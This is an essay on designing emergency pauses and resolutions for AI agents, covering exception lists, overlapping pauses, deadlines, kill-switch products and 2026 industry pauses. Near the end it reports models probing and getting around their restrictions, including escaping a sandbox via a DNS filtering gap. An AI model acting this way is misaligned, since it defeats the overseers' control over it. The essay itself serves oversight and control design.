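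Narrow exceptions reduce what a paused agent can achieve through an exempt one, but don't stop it from asking. The company can bar exempt agents from accepting tasks during the pause, or check where each task came from. Suppose the system records the chain of agents $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$ that passed a task along, where the last one submits the event. The node can then require

$$\{a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n\} \subseteq X$$

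A payment that the invoice agent requested through the incident-response agent would fail this test because the invoice agent isn't exempt. A helper would fail too unless the finance director had named it. The test can miss instructions that agents pass on without leaving a record, for example in a shared document or on a message board like the one that OpenAI's agents built. During a pause, it seems safer to require a person's approval for expensive actions, whichever agent requests them.

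A written reason for each exception should also slow the growth of the list. A colleague can check a specific reason such as "Salaries are due today", which will no longer be true tomorrow, whereas a vague one such as "Important to sales" would justify almost any exception.

### Two pauses at once

In a large emergency, two people may each order a pause without knowing about the other's order. Suppose the finance director pauses all agents except monitoring and payroll from 10:00 to 14:00. At 10:30 the head of IT, who suspects the payroll agent's key has leaked, orders a one-hour pause of all agents except monitoring and incident response.

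Moloch's registry can hold any number of suspensions but only one pause, so the second order replaces the first, together with its exceptions and its end time. The alternative is to keep both and let an agent act only if it is exempt from every pause in force. If pause $i$ runs from $s_i$ to $e_i$ with exceptions $X_i$, agent $a$ may act at time $t$ only if

$$\big(\forall i : \; s_i \le t < e_i \Rightarrow a \in X_i\big) \land \neg S(a,t)$$

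While the two pauses overlap, the exceptions are the intersection of the two lists:

| Time | Who may act in Moloch | Who may act if both pauses count |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:30 | Monitoring, payroll | Monitoring, payroll |
| 10:30 to 11:30 | Monitoring, incident response | Monitoring |
| 11:30 to 14:00 | Every agent | Monitoring, payroll |
| From 14:00 | Every agent | Every agent |

The third row shows the worst result. The head of IT wanted to stop more agents, but her order ended the finance director's pause two and a half hours early, and the invoice agent can start paying again at 11:30. She could have done the same damage at 11:00 by lifting what she believed was only her own pause, because the function that lifts a pause doesn't let the caller specify which one. Someone could secretly end a pause by declaring a new one that lasts a millisecond.

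Combining the lists so that exemption from either pause is enough to keep an agent running would also be a mistake. The payroll agent would keep running from 10:30 to 11:30 even though the head of IT suspects that a thief holds its key.

Replacing one pause with another also makes the outcome depend on the order in which messages arrive. If server A receives the finance director's four-hour pause before the one-hour pause, and server C receives them in reverse, A ends up with the one-hour pause and C with the four-hour pause. After 11:30, A accepts the invoice agent's events and C refuses them. Intersecting the pauses gives the same result in either order, so all nodes that have received both agree. Numbering the pauses would also make the nodes agree, but on the shorter pause.

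The intersection can stop too much. In the example, it blocks the incident-response agent for an hour when the head of IT needs it, because the finance director didn't think to exempt it. If one list contained only monitoring and the other only incident response, no agent could act, not even a currency agent in the middle of a trade. The head of IT could ask the finance director to amend her pause, if she can reach her. The company should probably approve a short list of exceptions in advance and include it in every pause, with each exception limited to particular actions for the reasons above.

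Replacement is convenient when somebody only wants to correct an order. The finance director made a controlled stop of the currency agent by issuing a second pause with fewer exceptions. This works under either rule because the longer list contains every exception on the shorter one, so their intersection is the shorter list. To add an exception under the intersection rule, however, she has to withdraw the old pause and issue the new one in a single step, or the agents can run briefly in between. Each pause therefore needs an identifier, so that she can replace her own without affecting anybody else's. Moloch would need a list of pauses instead of its single slot, similar to the list it already keeps for suspensions.

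### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An exception works only if someone can tell who qualifies for it. The US government's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models stopped more people than it named because nobody could tell who was exempt. The order concerned access to the models, so it covered people talking to them as well as agents running on them.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Two statements by the company, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), give the sequence:

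- **9 June:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time:** The government orders it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disables both models for all customers. Its other models stay available.
- **26 June:** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
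- **30 June:** The government lifts the export controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms is to follow, and talks continue about the remaining Glasswing partners.

The order left US nationals free to use the models, so on paper it had a very large exception. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Write $X$ for the users whom an order exempts and $K$ for those whose status the company can check when a request arrives. If it refuses everyone it can't check, the users who keep their access are

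$$X \cap K$$

$K$ was effectively empty, so the exception covered nobody. If Anthropic had let unverified users through, it would have broken the order every time a foreign national used the model. The company could halt one model without halting the others, so customers lost access to Fable 5 but kept Opus 4.8.

Mythos 5 came back first, at least for some organisations, even though it had fewer safeguards. Neither statement explains why, but a short list of known partners is much easier to check than hundreds of millions of members of the public. A US organisation may also employ foreign nationals, so the approval seems to have let Anthropic use a list of organisations in place of a test it couldn't apply to each person.

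The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the halt was justified. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its first statement, it argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem and the government has not published its evidence. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) independently confirms that access returned worldwide.

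Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to detect the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. This replaced a 19-day halt for every user with a block on one kind of request. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, but users still have access to most of the model.

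The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI companies need to consider whether to have internal controls for establishing their users' nationality. These controls would make such an order easier to apply narrowly, but they could mean collecting identity documents from a great many people for an order that may never come. A company with 200 agents has a smaller version of the same task. If the finance director wants to exempt "agents that handle dangerous goods", someone must have labelled those agents before the emergency.

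### What current products can pause

Many emergencies don't require a global pause if the company can stop something smaller. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a kill switch that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent, or a whole tenant (everything that belongs to one customer of the platform). For the invoice agent, that might mean stopping one duplicate payment, the afternoon's conversation with a supplier, the agent itself, or every agent in the company.

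MuleSoft claims that a stopped agent can't get around the halt through another gateway, and that neighbouring agents refuse its requests. This would make it harder for a paused agent to work through others, though the announcement reports no tests. A single command restores the agent to its exact state before the halt. MuleSoft argues that people will act earlier on a suspicion if a false alarm interrupts work for only seconds, which is plausible. But if the agent was about to pay an invoice for the fifth time, it may go ahead with the payment once restored, so somebody should check its pending work first.

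AgentValet's *Suspend all agents* describes a wider command, which suspends every active agent in the account in one step when the user types SUSPEND. The service records each suspension separately in the audit log, and pending approvals expire. It deliberately has no button to reactivate all the agents, so the user has to confirm that each one is safe, although support staff can restore them together on request. Checking 200 agents at one minute each would take more than three hours. The page mentions no exceptions, so a company that needs its monitoring agent has to suspend it with the others and reactivate it first.

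Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, have had pause functions for years. The one in Chainlink's *PausePolicy* is an on/off switch. While it is on, the contract rejects every transaction that the policy covers, "regardless of any other conditions". Once it is off, transactions still have to pass any other policies that apply, much as an agent in Moloch still has to pass the check for individual suspensions after a pause.

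| Product | Exceptions to the widest halt | How that halt ends |
|---|---|---|
| Moloch | Any keys that the order lists | At a set time, or when somebody lifts it |
| MuleSoft | None described | With one restore command |
| AgentValet | None described | Agent by agent |
| Chainlink | None | When somebody turns the switch off |

If a pause switch allows no exceptions, there is no exemption list to abuse or exempt key to steal. That suits a contract that can safely hold money while inactive, but it would suit a process plant badly. Such a switch also can't record two separate pauses. If the finance director has already turned on Chainlink's switch, the head of IT gets an error when trying to turn it on again, because it is already on. When the finance director later turns it off, the switch has no record that the head of IT still wanted the contract paused.

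## Making every emergency reach a recorded resolution

The resolution rule requires every declared emergency to reach a recorded resolution eventually. The record is meant to show what went wrong and who judged it safe to let agents act again, because turning off a pause doesn't explain either.

### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on", and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later moment". Let $D(e)$ be true at the moment somebody declares emergency $e$, and $R(e)$ at the moment somebody records its resolution. The rule is

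$$\forall e : \; \Box\big(D(e) \Rightarrow \Diamond R(e)\big)$$

The formula means that whenever somebody declares an emergency, somebody later records a resolution of that same emergency. Without the label $e$, one resolution on Wednesday would satisfy the formula for both Monday's duplicate payments and Tuesday's stolen key.

As explained above, no finite log can prove that the company has broken this rule, because somebody could still add the missing resolution.

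A deadline turns the rule into a safety property, which a log can show to be broken. With a time limit $L$, the rule becomes

$$\forall e : \; \Box\big(D(e) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le L} R(e)\big)$$

Checking the deadline requires a reliable record of time. If only the suspended agent used the log, there may be no later entries to show that the deadline has passed. The nodes can solve this by writing a signed time entry every hour. An auditor who reads only server A's copy also can't rule out that somebody wrote the resolution on server C while C was disconnected.

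### What software can do at a deadline

A node can't write the resolution for the finance director, but it can make sure that the log contains one of these records by the deadline:

- **Resolution:** a person closes the emergency.
- **Extension:** a person sets a later deadline and gives a reason.
- **Escalation:** the emergency passes to somebody with more authority, who gets a new deadline.
- **Unresolved:** the node records that the deadline passed without a decision.

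The node can write the last record itself, so software can enforce a rule that requires one of the four, as long as a node is running and its clock is correct.

Extensions can defeat the purpose of this rule. If the finance director writes "waiting for the supplier" every afternoon and moves the deadline to the next day, she can do so for 400 days without missing a deadline. Limiting the number of extensions doesn't help if one extension can last a century, and limiting their length doesn't help if there can be any number of them. A company needs both limits, and a final authority who can neither extend the deadline nor pass the decision on. If the first deadline comes after time $L$, each of at most $n$ extensions lasts no longer than $E$, and the final authority has time $F$, the emergency ends within

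$$T_{max} = L + nE + F$$

Suppose the finance director has seven hours and can extend the deadline twice, by up to three days each time, after which the chief executive has one day. An emergency declared at 10:00 on Monday then closes by 17:00 the following Monday. The number of extensions left falls with each use and can't fall forever, as Alpern and Schneider's method for proving liveness requires.

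If the chief executive does not answer either, the node applies an outcome the company chose in advance, such as permanently removing the agent, and records that nobody established the cause. An auditor can then at least count how often emergencies close without an explanation.

Staff could still get around the limits by closing an emergency as a false alarm and declaring it again the next morning. A new declaration about the same fault should therefore cite the old one and carry over only its remaining extensions.

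### Moloch's five resolutions

Moloch defines five ways for an emergency to end, but only three of them really end it:

| Resolution | What it has to state | Does it close the emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | An explanation | Yes, if the explanation is right |
| Fixed | A description of the fix | Yes, once somebody has tested the fix |
| Agent removed | Nothing further | Yes, if the agent has lost all access |
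| Restrictions remain | A review date | No |
| Escalated | The name of an authority | No |

"False alarm" is the easiest resolution to write and probably the easiest to get wrong. Axios reported that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the test didn't need to be stopped. An explanation of why an alarm was false should therefore be specific enough to check. For example, a reviewer can check "The four payments were for four deliveries" if it includes the delivery numbers.

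A fix can also be too narrow. If the supplier stops sending duplicates, the invoice agent may still pay duplicates from another supplier. A declaration in Moloch can cite logged events as evidence, but a resolution has no evidence field, so the finance director can't formally attach the test that convinced her.

"Agent removed" is the only resolution with no details of its own. The module does not check that the agent has lost its key, and removing the agent may leave the original fault in place for its replacement.

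When restrictions remain until a review date, the emergency is still open and has a new deadline. Moloch accepts any review date, even one in the past, and the module does nothing when the date arrives. Some restrictions are meant to be permanent, though. If the company decides that the agent will always need approval for payments above $5,000, that limit is the fix, and the finance director can record it as one.

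An escalation transfers the decision to somebody else. Moloch stores the authority's name as free text and doesn't require a deadline or an acknowledgement. If the finance director writes "police" but nobody calls them, the emergency still has a recorded resolution. A company that uses Moloch should treat records of escalations and continuing restrictions as progress reports.

Each resolution also holds only one outcome. After a global pause, a company might return 180 agents to work, restrict 15 and remove five. It would need to record a separate outcome for each agent and note any whose halt was still indeterminate.

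### What Moloch leaves optional

A declaration can include an expected resolution time, but no function in the module acts on it. The overdue test uses only the clock and the priority and doesn't check whether a resolution exists, so a High emergency closed in forty seconds is still reported as overdue a year later. A dashboard built on this test would eventually list every emergency ever declared.

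To create a resolution, a program must supply an event identifier, an outcome and the resolver's name. The module doesn't check that the identifier belongs to a declaration, that the emergency is still open or that the resolver is allowed to close it. The program can also set the resolution's time itself, so a resolution can be dated earlier than its declaration.

Resolving an emergency and lifting a suspension are separate operations. If the finance director records "fixed", the agent stays suspended until somebody changes the registry. If she records "agent removed" after a temporary suspension has expired, the agent can still work. A colleague can also lift the suspension without recording a resolution.

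A resolution may include a post-mortem, an analysis of the emergency after it is over. Moloch divides it into a summary, root cause, impact, actions taken, preventive measures and lessons. For the invoice agent, part of it might read:

- **Root cause:** the agent treated an invoice with a new reference number as new, even when the supplier, amount and delivery were the same.
- **Impact:** five payments of one invoice, of which the supplier has repaid three and still owes one.
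- **Prevention:** compare delivery numbers before every payment.

The post-mortem is also optional for closing an emergency, because analysis often takes much longer than repair. OpenAI began containing the July incident on 20 July and published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, 37 days later. If a company kept a repaired invoice agent stopped for that long to wait for a post-mortem, its staff would probably write a careless one to get the agent back.

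A separate deadline for the post-mortem seems better, perhaps thirty days after the resolution. This is awkward in Moloch because a post-mortem exists only as part of a resolution. A company that closes an emergency today and finishes its analysis next month has to write a second resolution or add a new type of record that cites the original resolution.

### A suspension that ends before its emergency

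Suppose the finance director suspends the invoice agent for one hour because she expects a quick answer from the supplier:

- **10:00:** She declares the emergency, with an expected resolution time of 17:00.
- **10:40:** The supplier promises to check its records.
- **11:00:** The suspension expires.
- **11:05:** The agent pays the invoice again, and every node accepts the event.
- **16:30:** The supplier confirms the fault and repairs it, and she records the emergency as fixed.

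Nobody has broken any of the three rules, because the agent wasn't suspended at 11:05, no global pause was in force, and the emergency reached a resolution the same day. The problem is that no rule connects the end of a suspension to the decision about the emergency.

A fourth rule can connect them. While an emergency is open, the agent it halted may do only what a recorded decision permits. Write $O(e)$ if emergency $e$ is open, $A(x)$ if the halted agent performs action $x$, and $P(x,e)$ if a decision recorded since the halt permits that action. Then

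$$\Box\big(O(e) \land A(x) \Rightarrow P(x,e)\big)$$

This is a safety property, so a node can enforce it by refusing the agent's events. A timer can remind the finance director to review the halt, but it can't end the halt while the emergency is open.

The corrected design has three states:

| State | What the agent may do | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing, or only what a recorded decision permits | A person closes, extends or escalates the emergency |
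| With the final authority | The same | The final authority closes the emergency |
| Closed | What the resolution permits | A new emergency can cite this one |

If a deadline passes without any of these steps, the node acts:

```
when the deadline of emergency e passes:
    if e is open:
        record "unresolved at deadline"
        pass e to the final authority and set the last deadline
    else if e is with the final authority:
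        apply the default chosen in advance for this agent
        close e and record "no cause established"
```

In the example, the agent would still be stopped at 11:05. At noon the finance director could let it read invoices again by recording that decision, and the 17:00 deadline would stay the same. If she fell ill that afternoon, the emergency would pass to the chief executive at 17:00. An extension is the only step that doesn't bring the emergency closer to its end, and the limits on extensions prevent the emergency from going on forever.

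The nodes have to save the deadlines and the number of remaining extensions to disk so that a restart doesn't erase them. If every node is down when a deadline passes, the first one to restart should carry out the missed step before accepting any events.

### Resume or stay stopped

The company has to choose in advance what happens if even the final authority doesn't answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent is still faulty, $F$ the hourly loss if a faulty agent runs, and $S$ the hourly loss if a sound agent stays stopped. Keeping the agent stopped costs less on average if

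$$qF > (1-q)S, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{S}{S+F}$$

If a faulty invoice agent loses $2,000 an hour and stopping a sound one costs $100 an hour in late fees, the agent should stay stopped whenever the chance of a remaining fault is above about 5%. The two losses might be reversed for an agent that orders a hospital's blood supplies, which should then resume unless the chance of a remaining fault is above about 95%.

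The default also affects how people behave before the deadline. If the agent resumes automatically, the staff who depend on it have little reason to finish the investigation, and an attacker who controls it only has to delay the reviewers. If the agent stays stopped, the staff who depend on it will press for a decision, but honest staff might hesitate to order a halt that could last a week.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system in which one component judges what an agent intends to do, and controls on the network, identities, endpoints and data carry out its decision. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the component can pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify its request, defer an action until a condition is met, or roll back an effect. The system fails closed, meaning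 that an action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it carries out its part.

If nobody responds by the deadline, failing closed would keep a paused agent stopped, because silence isn't approval. But Tallam states the principle for individual actions, where a short wait usually does little harm, so it doesn't settle what to do with an agent that has been paused for a week. One possible compromise is to use the option to narrow permissions, so that the invoice agent resumes at the deadline but can only prepare payments for a person to approve. Evidence for the overall design is limited, since Tallam has tested its decision component but not the full system with live agents.

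Khan's contract for agent frameworks has no liveness requirement, so a pause that never ends satisfies it. This is sensible for a framework, which can't make the finance director answer, but her employer can set her a deadline and appoint a deputy.

The right default may also depend on whether anyone is available to ask. OpenAI's Astra models run with a monitor that can pause a task if it detects possibly unauthorised behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex may get a request to review the action before the task continues. If the task runs through the API, the interface that other programs use, it stops.

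### Who may close an emergency

Neither the halted agent nor any agent it can influence should ever be able to close the emergency. Deciding which person should close it is harder. The finance director knows why she ordered the halt, but she is also responsible for paying suppliers on time and may accept a weak fix to get the agent back. Requiring one signature to stop the agent and two to resume it would make a hasty restart less likely, provided the second signer doesn't need the agent's work.

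OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent's whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if something looks wrong and alerts the user, who decides whether the alarm was false and the session can continue. The user knows best what they asked for but also wants the task finished. Relying on the user alone seems acceptable for editing a document, but a payment or a change to somebody else's server should have a second reviewer.

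The authority to close an emergency should belong to a role with named deputies, so that it isn't lost when one person leaves. A company has to write these rules itself because the law provides little guidance on when a halted agent may resume.

Two authorised people can also disagree without knowing it. Suppose server C loses contact with A and B during an emergency:

- **14:00:** The finance director records "fixed" on server A.
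- **14:05:** The head of IT, who has found the agent's key on an attacker's computer, records "agent removed" on server C.
- **14:30:** The link returns, and the log contains both resolutions.

If the later timestamp wins, the agent stays removed, but only by luck. Had the head of IT acted at 13:55, the finance director's resolution would have put a stolen key back into use. A safer rule is to rank the outcomes by how much they let the agent do and apply the strictest until a person settles the disagreement:

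$$\text{reinstated} < \text{restricted} < \text{removed}, \qquad r = \max(r_1, r_2)$$

The maximum doesn't depend on which resolution arrives first, so A, B and C all reach the same result. This rule should apply only when neither resolver had seen the other's record. If it always applied, nobody could deliberately reinstate an agent after an earlier removal. A later resolution can show that its resolver had seen the earlier one by citing it as the resolution being replaced.

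The agent could still make payments through A or B between 14:00 and 14:30. Requiring every node to agree before an agent resumes would prevent this, but then a single broken node could keep every halted agent stopped. A company might require full agreement only for agents that move large sums, and let a majority of nodes reinstate other agents.

### Fresh credentials on restart

Reinstating an agent with its old key also restores access for anyone who has copied that key. After any emergency that might involve a theft, the company should permanently revoke the old key and issue a new one. This also blocks requests that the agent signed with the old key before the halt. After an obvious false alarm, a new epoch number blocks those requests with less work.

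Before issuing the new key, the company should check for other open emergencies involving the same agent. Moloch lists suspensions by key, so if the security team has separately suspended the invoice agent, that suspension doesn't affect the new key. The resolution should record both the old and new keys so that an auditor can connect the agent's earlier actions with its later ones.

Credentials for outside services may also need replacing. While investigating the July incident, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced.

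### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work, mostly training and testing, several times in 2026. These pauses were much broader than suspending one agent, but they can be judged by the same standard. The table shows what OpenAI stopped, what it said had to happen before work resumed, and whether it announced that the pause had ended. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

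| What stopped | Condition for resuming | Published end |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model, before 20 July | None published beforehand | Yes, together with the pause itself, without exact dates |
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | New security requirements for each workload | Partial, with many still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Yes, without exact dates |
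| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Yes, restarted on 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, in September | A confirmed repair and further security testing | Yes, restarted on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's safety criteria | None found |

The long-running model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restrictions, then got around them and posted results to a public GitHub page. OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from such failures, and then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. This is useful evidence for a resolution of "fixed", although the set of situations was small and a replay doesn't always take the same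 course. But the public learned of the pause only after it was over, so nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed if the company had never resolved it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one, which lets safe work resume while the rest waits. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists some conditions that an outsider with enough access could test. For example, a single compromised workload shouldn't be enough to give an agent unauthorised internet access. The condition for the largest training run was vaguer, because the post doesn't specify how much more evidence of alignment would be enough. On 1 September OpenAI announced that this run had restarted four days earlier under new requirements. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs and gave no date for deciding about them.

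Under the same August post, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run didn't stop automatically as intended, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had top priority, that was about five times as long as the rule allowed, so a written default is unreliable unless software carries it out.

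OpenAI then paused its most capable models and decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of agents tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before it restarted training on 1 October. It had also decided never to resume training the model that caused the incident. In Moloch's terms, this emergency ended with "agent removed" for that model and "fixed" for the others.

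This is the closest any of the pauses came to a proper recorded resolution, because OpenAI stated its conditions beforehand and later reported what it had done to meet them. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them, and it announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

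The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra has no clear ending. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and mentioned the earlier model's delay in a document the next day. The newer model may have made the older one unnecessary, but searches found no statement that OpenAI had abandoned the older model or still planned to release it. Moloch has no resolution type for this case either, but adding a sixth, "superseded", would cover it.

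Anthropic's latest delay has a review date but, as far as the coverage shows, no limit on extensions. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, so it isn't an emergency. Unlimited extensions matter less here than they would for a forgotten invoice agent, because AI companies lose ground to competitors every week they wait and are therefore more likely to end a pause too early than to leave it open forever. For such pauses, published evidence that the company has met its conditions is probably more useful than a cap on extensions.
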